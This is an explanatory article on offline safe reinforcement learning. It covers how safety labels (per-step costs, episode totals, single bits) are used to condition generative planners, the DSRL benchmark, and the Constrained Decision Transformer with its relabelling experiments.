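# Risk-labelled offline datasets for conditioning generative planners on safety

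## Offline safe reinforcement learning and generative planners

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from recorded behaviour while keeping safety violations within a limit. It grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number (the reward). The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. In online reinforcement learning, the agent improves by trial and error, which suits video games better than driving or hospital care, where the trials can hurt someone.

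Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded trajectories, with no new interaction between the agent and its environment. Each trajectory is one episode of states, actions and rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medical treatment as an example, where the trajectories are the histories of real patients and the actions are the treatments their physicians chose.

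Safe offline reinforcement learning also adds a cost to the recordings, a non-negative number, often 0 or 1, that marks a safety violation at a step, such as a robot entering a hazard zone. The wider term "safety label" covers any annotation of how safe a step, state, segment or whole trajectory is. A generative planner is a model of recorded behaviour that generates actions or trajectories. If the recordings have safety labels, a user may be able to request behaviour that stays within a stated cost.

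### The constrained decision process

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step, and a cost limit κ completes the problem. Write R(τ) for the total reward of a trajectory τ and C(τ) for its total cost. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the goal as finding the policy π that solves

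maximize E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ,

where E is the average over the trajectories that π produces. Some papers call κ the budget or the threshold, and some discount later costs so that they count for less. To compare tasks with different limits, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use normalized cost, which is the measured episode cost divided by the limit. A policy counts as safe at 1 or below, so one that averages 30 against a limit of 20 scores 1.5 and fails.

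The traditional method maximizes reward minus λ times cost, and raises λ whenever the policy exceeds the cost limit κ. This works well online. Offline, the learner has to estimate a new policy's cost from trajectories that other policies produced, and Liu and colleagues point out that errors in this estimate do more harm than errors in the reward estimate. Overestimating every policy's reward by the same amount doesn't change their ranking, but cost estimates are compared with a fixed limit, so a small underestimate yields an unsafe policy and a small overestimate yields an overly cautious one. λ is also tuned to one value of κ, so changing the limit requires retraining. Much of the interest in generative planners comes from the prospect of changing the limit after training.

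### Three safety demands

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still far exceed that limit in a single episode. For example, if the limit is 2 and a policy has a cost of 20 in one of ten episodes and zero in the rest, its average is exactly 2 and it passes.

A limit on every trajectory rules this out, because it requires C(τ) ≤ κ with probability one, but it still allows an episode with two violations. The strictest of the three demands is that no violation occur at any state, so the cost must be zero at every step, again with probability one. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven formulations, including these three, with the strictest expressed as a limit on each step's cost. They observe that stricter demands usually lower the reward, and that most offline work uses the average limit. In *Safe Offline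 Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) aim for the limit on every trajectory instead, because a single violation can be catastrophic in some domains. The difference matters when interpreting experimental results, because most are averages over test episodes, and no finite number of test episodes can establish a probability of one.

Wachi and colleagues also prove that a limit on a trajectory's total cost is equivalent to limiting each step's cost to whatever remains of that total after the earlier steps. An agent can therefore respect a limit on the whole episode by tracking one number, the amount of the limit that remains.

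### One episode, labelled three ways

An example episode has five steps with costs 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and a cost limit of 2. The cost-to-go at each step is the sum of costs from that step to the end.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost-to-go | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Allowance left before the step | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent breaks the limit at step 5, where it incurs a cost of 1 with no allowance left. Cost-to-go is easy to confuse with the remaining allowance. Cost-to-go describes what happened in the recording and can be computed only from the complete episode, while the allowance is how much more cost the user permits. Several planners are trained on cost-to-go but are given the allowance instead when they act.

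With a cost on every step, all of these numbers are available. If the data record only the episode's total cost of 3, the timing is lost. An episode with costs 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 has the same total, but its cost-to-go at step 4 is 0, while the original episode's is 2. A model can still learn what trajectories with a total cost of 3 look like, but it has no direct evidence of how much violation lies ahead at a given step.

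The coarsest label is a single bit per episode. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) sets this bit by whether the episode's total cost exceeds a limit. The bit doesn't record the size of the total, so under a limit of 2, totals of 3 and 300 get the same label, as do totals of 0 and 2. It also ties the data to one limit. If the user later raises the limit to 3, an episode with a total of 3 becomes acceptable, but the user can't identify it from the bit alone.

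Step costs show when a violation occurred, but they may not show which action caused it. The collision at step 4 could result from a swerve at step 3, which has a cost of 0. Coarser labels make the action even harder to identify. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, study recordings in which a supervisor halts the episode at the first violation. The example would then end at step 2, and its other two violations would be missing from the data.

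Gelo and colleagues reconstruct step costs by training a sequence model to predict, from the opening part of an episode, whether a violation will follow. The change in that prediction from one step to the next becomes the step's cost, and a correction at the last step makes the costs add up to the episode's original label. In simulated highway driving and robot reaching, they report roughly a fivefold drop in violation rates with no significant loss of reward. They also prove that the new costs leave the best policy unchanged, but the proof requires only that the sums match, so it would hold even if the model put the cost on the wrong step. The reconstruction relies on statistical association, so it identifies risky situations more reliably than the actions that caused them.

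Coarse labels are used because finer ones are expensive to collect. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) treats feedback on single states as too expensive in many settings, and instead turns trajectory-level feedback into a state classification problem with noisy labels. *TraCeS* (2025) also uses labels on whole trajectories, from which it learns how much each step contributed to a violation. Both methods need a labeller to keep giving feedback throughout training, which a purely offline dataset does not allow. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) compromises between step and episode labels by using short trajectory segments, each labelled safe or unsafe.

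### Two kinds of generative planner

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, and it predicts the next item of a sequence from the items before it. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies it to recorded episodes, representing each step by its return-to-go, state and action, in that order. Return-to-go is the sum of rewards from the present step to the end of the episode, the counterpart of cost-to-go. In training, the model learns to predict each recorded action from the sequence up to that step's state. To use the trained model, a person sets the first return-to-go to the return they want, and the model proposes an action. The program carries out the action, subtracts the reward received from the return-to-go, and runs the model again to get the next action.

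Conditioning a model on return can work better than imitation. In a toy example, Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks through a graph, with a reward of −1 for every step short of the goal. When conditioned on the highest possible return, the model generated shortest paths, although the data contained no expert demonstrations. On nine datasets of simulated walking and running, where 100 is an expert's score, the decision transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 46.4 for behaviour cloning, which is supervised imitation of the recorded actions.

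To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to a recorded trajectory in steps until almost only noise remains, and a network learns to predict the noise in each corrupted version. To generate a trajectory, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until a plausible trajectory is left. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) uses this method in a planner called Diffuser. Diffuser represents a plan as a grid with one column per time step, each holding a state and an action. It fills in all the columns together, so a goal at the end of the plan can shape its beginning. After each denoising step, the program overwrites the first state with the agent's current state so that the plan starts where the agent is. The agent carries out only the first action and then plans again.

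Diffuser generates states and actions jointly. The Decision Diffuser, introduced by Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, generates only states and uses a second network to infer the action that leads from one state to the next. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes diffusion planners, which produce trajectories or action sequences, from diffusion policies, which produce one action at a time.

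### Four uses of a safety label

The simplest way to use risk labels is to filter the dataset. BC-Safe, a standard baseline, discards the unsafe trajectories and trains a model by behavior cloning on the rest. This requires only one bit per episode, marking it safe or unsafe. At a limit of 2, the filter discards the entire five-step example, including its harmless steps. Changing the limit requires filtering and training again.

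Weighting keeps all the data but makes some of it count for more in training. Lin and colleagues describe COptiDICE as working out how often a good policy should visit each state and action, then cloning the recordings with weights to match. Weighting single steps by their safety can fail. Haroon and Fleming computed such weights from the exact costs, but on two simulated running tasks the policies still reached costs of 235 and 169 against a limit of 20. When they cloned only the trajectories known to be safe, the policies met the limit on eight of nine tasks. They explain that avoiding a hazard takes a series of actions that belong together, and step-by-step weights break the series up. On one navigation task, however, several weighted versions did meet the limit.

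Conditioning gives the model the label as an input alongside each recording during training. When the planner is used, a person sets the label to the value they want. Unsafe episodes remain useful as examples of high cost. The request can even go beyond any single recording. Ajay and colleagues trained a planner on robot paths that ended either inside a large circle or outside a smaller one within it. When they asked for both conditions at once, the planner produced paths that ended between the two circles. In *CDCP*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) condition a diffusion model on reward and cost, and report that it meets different cost limits in simulated driving without retraining. However, the training objective rewards accurate imitation given the label, and includes no check that a generated trajectory has the cost the user requested.

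The remaining use of risk labels is to train a separate predictor that steers sampling. Janner and colleagues train their trajectory model without reward labels, train a second network to estimate a trajectory's total reward, and nudge each denoising step in the direction that raises the estimate. A cost predictor can instead steer sampling toward lower estimated cost, as in TREBI, the planner of Lin and colleagues. RS-Diffuser, described in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), predicts a distribution of outcomes and can steer by its worst tail, so a user can choose at run time how much risk to accept. The same trajectory model can be used with many predictors, but the safety of the plans depends on the predictor's accuracy.

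Changing the sampling steps in this way is called guidance, and it overlaps with conditioning. Decision Diffuser, for example, does both without a separate predictor. Its network learns to denoise both with and without the label, and sampling exaggerates the difference between the two outputs.

It isn't obvious that more elaborate uses of the labels beat simply filtering the data. Chen and colleagues compared their transformer with cloning only the top 10, 25 or 40 per cent of the data by return. Where data were plentiful, filtering could match or beat other offline methods, but they considered it unrealistic because finding the right percentage requires trials in the environment. This objection mostly doesn't apply to safety labels, because the cost limit sets the cutoff.

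### Coverage and distribution shift

All four uses depend on what the recordings contain. Coverage is how well the data represent the states, actions and combinations of cost and reward that the policy will need. Dashcam footage from summer commutes has no examples of braking on ice, and better labels won't add them. Combinations matter as much as situations. If every quick trip in the footage broke the speed limit, the planner has no example to follow when asked for a trip that is both quick and lawful.

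Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the data and those the policy meets when it acts. A cloned policy's first mistake can lead to a situation missing from the data, where each further choice is a guess. Levine and colleagues cite a bound under which a cloned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the episode's length. Offline learning cannot avoid the shift altogether, because a policy that improves on the recorded behaviour has to depart from it somewhere.

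## The DSRL benchmark, with a cost label on every step

DSRL, short for Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning, is the most widely used collection of recordings with a cost on every step. Liu and colleagues released it in 2023 because D4RL, the usual test data for offline reinforcement learning, contains rewards but no safety violations. DSRL keeps D4RL's format and adds an array of costs. Researchers who study coarser labels often start from DSRL because they can compute those labels from the per-step costs.

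DSRL's 75,207 trajectories cover 38 tasks and come from three simulators. SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym simulate robots, and MetaDrive simulates road traffic.

| Source | Tasks | Trajectories | Maximum steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium, navigation | 16 | 40,310 | 500 or 1,000 |
| SafetyGymnasium, velocity | 5 | 11,399 | 1,000 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | 14,498 | 100 to 500 |
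| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

The amount of data varies widely between tasks. In BulletSafetyGym, the task of driving a car fast along a track has 651 trajectories, while running a four-legged robot in circles has 5,728.

### What counts as a violation

In a velocity task, a simulated body earns reward by moving forward. The simulator records a cost of 1 at each step where the body exceeds a speed limit, and 0 otherwise. Exceeding the speed limit earns a high reward. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which introduced this simulator, reports that an online algorithm with no safety constraint reached about 37 times the cost limit when it controlled a running figure called the half-cheetah. Adding the multiplier λ to that algorithm cut cost by 98 per cent and reward by 45 per cent across all velocity tasks.

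In a navigation task, a small robot has to reach a goal, press a button, push an object or drive in circles. According to *OSIL* (2026), which uses several of these tasks, the robot incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary, enters a marked hazard zone or touches an obstacle.

BulletSafetyGym has two kinds of task, running and circling. In the circling tasks, the reward is highest on a circle of fixed radius, but the safe region is a strip narrower than the circle. A robot that follows the most rewarding path therefore leaves the strip twice on every lap. In the running tasks, Liu and colleagues define the cost of a step as

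c = 1(|y| > y_lim) + 1(speed > v_lim),

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and y is the robot's sideways position. By this formula, a robot that speeds while outside the track incurs a cost of 2 in one step.

In a MetaDrive task, a car has to reach a destination and incurs costs for collisions, leaving the road and speeding. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes the nine driving tasks as combinations of three levels of road difficulty and three traffic densities.

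A cost of 0 or 1 doesn't measure how serious a violation is. A robot slightly over the speed limit gets the same label as one at twice the limit, so a planner that keeps its total cost to 10 may have committed ten trivial violations or ten serious ones. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes some graded costs, such as one that grows as a robot moves deeper into a hazard zone, but it provides simulated environments rather than a set of recordings.

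### How the recordings came about

For the robot tasks, Liu and colleagues produced the behaviour by training agents in the simulators with seven online safe reinforcement learning algorithms, four of which adjust a multiplier λ. They gradually raised or lowered the cost limit during training. Episodes were slow and careful under strict limits, and fast and risky under loose ones. They also kept the agents' actions fairly random throughout, since an agent that settles on one way of behaving too early can't adapt when the limit changes. The simulated agents committed many violations during training.

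Earlier in 2023, the same group made a smaller set of recordings in this way for the constrained decision transformer, a planner that takes the remaining cost as an input. Liu and colleagues give the schedule for the cost limit in each task. For the running car, the limit rose from 5 to 80 between training rounds 50 and 400.

The driving data instead come from cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of rules for simulated drivers. Liu and colleagues varied how aggressively the rules made the cars drive.

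Training runs like these produce thousands of nearly identical episodes, so the group thinned them out with a density filter. For the smaller dataset, they plotted each trajectory by total cost and total reward, divided the plot into a grid, and kept a fixed number of randomly chosen trajectories from each cell.

The filter gives a planner examples across a wide range of costs and rewards, which is useful if a user may later ask for any of them. It also changes how common each outcome is. Suppose an agent reaches the goal without a violation in 900 episodes and has a serious crash in 10. If each outcome falls in its own cell and each cell keeps 10 trajectories, the filtered data contain as many crashes as successes. A model trained on these data can learn what each outcome looks like but not how often the agent crashed. Two episodes with the same total cost and reward may also take different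 routes around the hazards, and Liu and colleagues accept that not every discarded trajectory was redundant.

### The cost-reward plot and its frontiers

The plot behind the density filter is also the usual way to describe a dataset. Each trajectory is a point, with its total cost on the horizontal axis and its total reward on the vertical axis. Liu and colleagues define three frontiers on it for a cost limit κ:

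- The Pareto frontier, PF(κ), is the highest reward among trajectories with a total cost of at most κ.
- The inverse Pareto frontier, IPF(κ), is the highest reward among trajectories with a total cost of at least κ.
- The reward frontier, RF(κ), is the highest reward among trajectories with a total cost of exactly κ.

Consider a dataset of six trajectories.

| Trajectory | A | B | C | D | E | F |
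|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Total reward | 40 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 80 | 90 |
| PF at that cost | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| IPF at that cost | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Each cost occurs once here, so the reward frontier is the row of total rewards. It rises and falls, and it has no value at a cost of 5 because no trajectory has that cost. The Pareto frontier never falls as the cost limit rises, because a higher limit allows more trajectories.

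The gap between the first two frontiers indicates how much temptation the data contain. Liu and colleagues call a dataset ε-reducible at the limit κ if

PF(κ) = IPF(κ) + ε.

At a limit of 2, the best safe trajectory is B, with a reward of 60, and the best trajectory at or above the limit is F, with 90. So ε is 60 − 90 = −30, and a learner that maximizes reward will copy F and break the limit. Removing E and F, the two trajectories that exceed the limit and have a higher reward than C, which is exactly at the limit, lowers the inverse Pareto frontier at 2 to 50 and raises ε to +10. Trajectory D still breaks the limit, but its reward is low, so a learner that maximizes reward now copies B, which is safe. The name comes from this case, in which the safety problem reduces to ordinary offline reinforcement learning.

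Liu and colleagues conjecture that, for a given task, a smaller ε makes the best safe policy harder to find. To test this, they removed the unsafe trajectories with high rewards from the data for two running tasks, one with a four-legged robot and one with a drone. As a fraction of the highest reward in the data, ε rose from −0.040 to 0.189 for the four-legged robot and from −0.281 to 0.102 for the drone. They then trained three ordinary offline methods, which ignore costs, on the full and the reduced data. With the reduced data, the average normalized cost of the decision transformer fell from 3.58 to 0.97. For BCQ and BEAR, which estimate how much reward each action will lead to, the cost fell from 4.20 to 0.85 for BCQ and from 1.08 to 0.28 for BEAR. The decision transformer kept its reward of about 73 on a scale of 100, while BCQ dropped from 79 to 62 and BEAR from 67 to 59.

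On the reduced data, four of the six combinations of method and task met the limit, compared with one of six on the full data. So methods that don't account for safety can become mostly safe if someone first removes the data that encourages unsafe behavior. But choosing what to remove required the cost labels, so this approach still depends on them. The experiment also compares only two values of ε per task, so it can't show that difficulty changes smoothly with ε.

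The measure also has a weakness, since it depends on the extreme points of the plot. If we add a lucky trajectory with zero cost and a reward of 95 to the six, ε at a limit of 2 jumps from −30 to +5, although E and F are still in the data and can mislead the learner. Such lucky episodes occur in DSRL's goal-reaching tasks, where the simulator places objects at random and sometimes leaves the robot a clear path, so the episode has a high reward and zero cost whatever the policy. Liu and colleagues warn that ε is unreliable for tasks this random, and that comparing it between tasks is meaningless.

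### Scoring a policy

To score a policy, a researcher runs it in the simulator and records its total reward and cost. The normalized reward is

(R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min),

where r_min and r_max are fixed reference values for the task. A policy can score below 0 or above 1 if it falls outside the reference range. The normalized cost is the episode cost divided by the limit, as before, with a small constant added to both numbers if the limit is zero. Safety takes priority over reward in the ranking. Liu and colleagues place any safe policy above any unsafe one, rank safe policies by reward, and rank unsafe ones by cost.

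The original benchmark uses three limits per task: 20, 40 and 80 for SafetyGymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two simulators. For each limit, Liu and colleagues trained three policies from different random seeds and ran each for 20 episodes, so a published score is an average over 180 episodes.

Averaging over limits makes the test lenient, because a policy can pass while exceeding the strictest limit. For example, a SafetyGymnasium policy that ignores the limit and always has a cost of 34 gets normalized costs of 1.70, 0.85 and 0.43. These average 0.99, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 70 per cent. Later researchers often choose their own limits. Haroon and Fleming use 20 for velocity tasks and 25 for navigation, and a later retest of several planners uses 10. Scores from papers with different limits are not directly comparable.

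The original scores are also optimistic because Liu and colleagues tuned each method's settings by running policies in the simulator. They did this to find each method's best performance, but someone with only a fixed set of recordings cannot tune this way.

### Cloning everything or only the safe part

The two simplest baselines imitate recorded actions and differ only in their data. BC-All trains on every trajectory, while BC-Safe trains only on those within the cost limit. In the first version of the benchmark, Liu and colleagues averaged the results over 15 selected SafetyGymnasium tasks. Normalized cost fell from 2.30 with BC-All to 0.60 with BC-Safe, and reward fell from 0.34 to 0.27. The full results cover all 38 tasks.

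| Tasks | Cost, BC-All | Cost, BC-Safe | Reward, BC-All | Reward, BC-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium, 15 selected | 2.30 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| SafetyGymnasium, all 21 | 3.03 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| BulletSafetyGym, all 8 | 3.36 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| MetaDrive, all 9 | 2.06 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

BC-All is not given the cost limit, so it should behave the same way at all three limits. If so, its score of 2.30 corresponds to a cost of about 79 per episode. Costs are higher over all 21 tasks than over the 15 selected tasks mainly because the selection leaves out two velocity tasks and the four circling tasks, and BC-All scores between 3.98 and 6.44 on the circling tasks.

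Over the whole benchmark, BC-All meets the cost limit on 7 tasks and BC-Safe on 31. That is a large gain from one bit per trajectory, and any more elaborate use of the labels has to improve on it. The reward lost to filtering varies widely. For the half-cheetah, filtering cut the normalized cost from 13.1 to 0.54 and the reward only from 0.97 to 0.88. On the driving task with medium roads and sparse traffic, it cut the reward from 0.83 to 0.33.

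Training on safe data doesn't guarantee a safe policy. On the harder of the two car-circling tasks in SafetyGymnasium, BC-Safe had a normalized cost of 3.38, even though every trajectory it imitated met the limit. Distribution shift is a likely reason. Liu and colleagues note that most methods do better on the nearly identical circling tasks in BulletSafetyGym, and suggest that its shorter episodes make training easier.

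### Why errors in estimated cost do so much damage

Unlike cloning, four other baselines need an estimate of how safe a new policy will be. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add the multiplier λ to BCQ and BEAR, while CPQ and COptiDICE were designed for offline learning under safety constraints. On the 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks, the four baselines have average normalized costs between 2.65 and 3.29, far above BC-Safe's 0.75.

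Liu and colleagues attribute these failures chiefly to errors in estimating cost. A method that uses a multiplier repeats an update such as

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − κ)),

where Ĉ is the estimated cost of the current policy and η is a small step size. Suppose the limit is 20 and the policy's true cost is 24, but the estimate is 18. The update lowers λ each time until the penalty vanishes, and the policy becomes riskier. If the true cost is 18 and the estimate is 24, λ keeps rising and the policy becomes ever more timid. An online learner would soon correct this, because it measures the cost of its current policy in every round. An offline learner has only the estimate. The same error of 6 in every policy's estimated reward would do no harm, because it wouldn't change which policy ranks first.

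BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ use Q-learning, which makes it harder to estimate cost accurately. A Q-function estimates the total reward or cost that will follow an action. Training adjusts each cost estimate towards the cost of the present step plus the estimate for the next step, so an error late in an episode spreads to earlier steps. The cost limits are also small compared with the length of an episode. A limit of 20 over 1,000 steps allows violations on 2 per cent of steps, so an error of two percentage points is enough to make a policy that commits violations on 4 per cent of steps look safe. The search for a better policy makes the problem worse because it favours actions with high estimated reward and low estimated cost, including those whose cost has been underestimated.

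CPQ incurred too much cost on some tasks and earned too little reward on others. On one button-pressing task, its normalized cost was 12.51. On all nine driving tasks, its cost was at most 0.08, but its reward was slightly below zero, a score a car could get by barely moving. Cost estimates that are too low on some tasks and too high on others would produce this pattern, but the scores alone can't rule out other causes, such as poorly chosen settings. Liu and colleagues tuned the safety-related settings at a single limit of 40 and then used them at every limit.

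### Simulator labels and real recordings

DSRL's labels are exact because the simulator tracks every position and speed. Human labellers miss events, disagree about borderline cases and notice some violations late. The benchmark has optional filters that corrupt or remove trajectories. However, people's mistakes are likely to cluster in situations that are hard to judge, and a filter that relabels a set percentage of risky trajectories doesn't reproduce that pattern.

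A deeper problem is that DSRL results cannot reveal hazards the task designers failed to foresee, because the same cost function labels the training data and scores the finished policy. If the designers of a driving task forgot to penalize tailgating, the recordings would contain no label for it, and a planner that learned to tailgate would still get a perfect safety score.

Real logs also contain a narrower range of behaviour. Liu and colleagues varied the cost limits to fill the cost-reward plot, but professional drivers or nurses mostly work at one level of caution, so their records would fill only a small part of it. Liu and colleagues call for applications that use real data, and warn that researchers may fit their methods too closely to three simulators. The limitations listed in *Safety-Gymnasium* include constraints that arise when people and machines work together, and doubt about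 whether its results carry over to complex real settings.

Three years on, the benchmark is still in regular use. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, from November 2026, runs all its experiments on DSRL. The *DSRL* code repository lists the same 38 datasets, and much of the newer work derives other kinds of label from them. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* uses them to generate synthetic human feedback. *OSIL* takes trajectories with more than half the maximum reward and picks 50 with especially high costs as examples of what to avoid. These synthetic labels let researchers study coarse or indirect feedback, but they still depend on the simulator's definition of a violation.

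A more basic objection is that a cost function may be as hard to write down as a reward function, because real safety rules depend on context and are hard to measure with sensors. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *DexDICE* and rearrange the DSRL data so that the learner sees neither rewards nor costs. The learner gets one set of demonstrations that are safe but possibly slow, another that are effective but possibly unsafe, and a larger unlabelled set that shows how actions change the state. It imitates the effective demonstrations as closely as it can while keeping to states and actions that the safe ones cover. A person has to judge which demonstrations are safe instead of writing a cost formula, and any unsafe action included by mistake becomes permitted. The two sets must also overlap somewhat, because the learner can't copy an effective route that no safe demonstration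 comes near. Seo and colleagues also used recordings of people steering a real mobile robot by remote control to train it to navigate, and their method substantially outperformed the alternatives they tested.

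## Constrained Decision Transformer, conditioned on remaining cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) extends the decision transformer so that a user can request a cost as well as a reward. Liu and colleagues designed it in 2023 to avoid two weaknesses of methods that adjust a multiplier λ. Those methods have to estimate the cost of a policy no one has run, and they tie each policy to one cost limit. CDT learns to imitate recorded actions given their labels, without estimating costs, and the user can enter a different limit for every episode.

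### Four tokens per step

CDT adds the cost-to-go to the decision transformer's inputs, so each step becomes four tokens, the units that a transformer reads:

return-to-go, cost-to-go, state, action.

Both sums come directly from the recordings. The three-layer network takes only the last ten steps as input, so these running totals are its main record of earlier steps.

The original decision transformer outputs a single action. CDT outputs a normal distribution over actions, and the program draws an action from it at random. Training minimizes

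−log π(a | o) − w · entropy(π(· | o)),

where o is the input up to the current state, a is the recorded action and w is a weight. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The logarithm pushes the model to give the recorded action a high probability, while the entropy term keeps it from becoming too certain.

Liu and colleagues explain the random choice with an example. A state has three actions with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and costs of 0, 0 and 10, and the data contain only the first two. A model that extrapolates the trend may predict that the unseen action is both safe and the most rewarding. A deterministic policy always takes that action, at a cost of 10. A policy that picks actions in proportion to their rewards takes it half the time, for an average cost of 5. Randomness lowers the average cost of a wrong prediction without correcting the prediction, and it can make the policy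 worse when the prediction is right.

The trained model runs in the same loop as the decision transformer, except that the user also enters the cost limit as the first cost-to-go. After each action, the program subtracts both the observed reward r and the observed cost c:

R ← R − r, C ← C − c.

The model therefore receives the remaining allowance. In the earlier five-step example, which broke a limit of 2 at its last step, any further step would start with an allowance of −1. A recorded cost-to-go can't be negative, because it is a sum of non-negative costs. So once the agent exceeds the limit, when caution matters most, the model receives an input that never occurred in training.

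The subtraction also requires measuring cost after every action, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation of the method. If a real robot's sensors miss a collision, the allowance stays too high for the rest of the episode.

In the training data, a label of 10 marks a step after which the cost was exactly 10, but a user who enters 10 means at most 10. A model that reproduced its training data perfectly would therefore incur the full cost of 10.

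### Requests that no recording can meet

A user can request more reward than any trajectory in the data achieves at the requested cost. The six trajectories from the previous section have costs and rewards of A (0, 40), B (1, 60), C (2, 50), D (3, 45), E (4, 80) and F (6, 90). Suppose the user requests a reward of 75 and a cost of 2. The only trajectory with a cost of 2 is C, and its reward is 50. The closest match on reward is E, which exceeds the cost limit. Imitation alone does not train the model to put the limit ahead of the reward. The user could avoid the conflict by requesting less reward, but would have to know the best achievable reward at every limit.

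Liu and colleagues deal with this by adding impossible requests to the training data, each paired with a safe answer. For the request above, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a cost at random from the range in the data, here 2.
2. Draw a reward above the best one recorded at exactly that cost, here 75.
3. Find the trajectory with the highest reward among those that cost at most 2. This is B, with a reward of 60 and a cost of 1.
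4. Copy B, adding 75 − 60 = 15 to every return-to-go and 2 − 1 = 1 to every cost-to-go. Leave the states and actions alone.
5. Add the copy to the training data.

If B has five steps, its labels might change like this.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Return-to-go, recorded | 60 | 50 | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| Return-to-go, relabelled | 75 | 65 | 50 | 40 | 25 |
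| Cost-to-go, recorded | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost-to-go, relabelled | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Because the shift is constant, the relabelled values still fall by the observed reward and cost at each step. They match what the subtraction loop would produce if a user requested a reward of 75 and a cost of 2 and the agent then repeated B. The copy ends 15 units short of the requested reward and 1 unit under the cost limit. From many such copies, the model learns to stay within the cost limit and fall short on reward when it can't achieve both.

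The algorithm depends heavily on the best safe trajectory, so one lucky or mislabelled episode can corrupt many copies. Liu and colleagues tested this on a drone-running task by giving between 0.1 and 2 per cent of the high-cost trajectories a false cost below the limit. They tried two safeguards. The first copies a trajectory drawn at random from near the best safe one, which kept the normalized cost at or below 0.86. The second removes trajectories from sparsely filled parts of the cost-reward plot. It worked with up to 1.5 per cent mislabelled, but at 2 per cent the normalized cost reached 1.32.

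### The first experiment

Liu and colleagues tested CDT on five BulletSafetyGym tasks with a cost limit of 10. Each score is an average over three random seeds, with 20 episodes per seed. In the table, rewards are on a scale of 100, and the last column shows the number of tasks with a normalized cost of at most 1.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean normalized cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
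| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 |
| CDT without the entropy term | 82.5 | 0.74 | 4 |
| CDT without relabelling | 85.0 | 1.54 | 0 |
| CDT with deterministic actions | 86.0 | 4.55 | 1 |
| Decision transformer with a cost token | 86.4 | 4.42 | 0 |
| BC-Safe | 71.0 | 0.39 | 5 |

A decision transformer with only a cost token added broke the cost limit on every task. Only CDT and BC-Safe stayed within the limit on all five. CDT earned more reward than BC-Safe on each task, but over half of its average gain came from drone running, where CDT scored 64 and BC-Safe scored 33.

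Car running accounts for much of the two largest average costs in the table. On that task, the plain transformer with a cost token had a normalized cost of 11.83, and CDT with deterministic actions had 17.53. Without it, their averages fall to 2.57 and 1.30. Cloning all the car-running data, safe and unsafe, gave a cost of only 0.01, so the data alone don't explain these violations, which seem to come from conditioning the model on an extreme reward. The evidence for relabelling is more consistent across tasks, because removing it raised the cost to between 1.35 and 1.89 on all five. The entropy term made little difference.

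Another test kept the requested cost fixed while raising the requested reward. With relabelling, the actual reward rose and then levelled off, and the cost stayed within the limit. Without relabelling, the cost kept rising until it exceeded the limit.

Liu and colleagues also held the requested reward fixed and varied the requested cost, including values above any in the data. They compared CDT with a simple cloned policy that receives the state and the episode's total cost. When the requested cost exceeded the highest in the data, the cloned policy's actual cost rose sharply in car running, and its reward dropped in the other tasks. CDT's actual cost rose with the request within the range of the data, levelled off beyond it, and stayed below the request throughout. This is a mild form of extrapolation, because a policy whose cost levels off under a looser limit is automatically safe. Most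 safety concerns are about tighter limits, where the data may have few examples.

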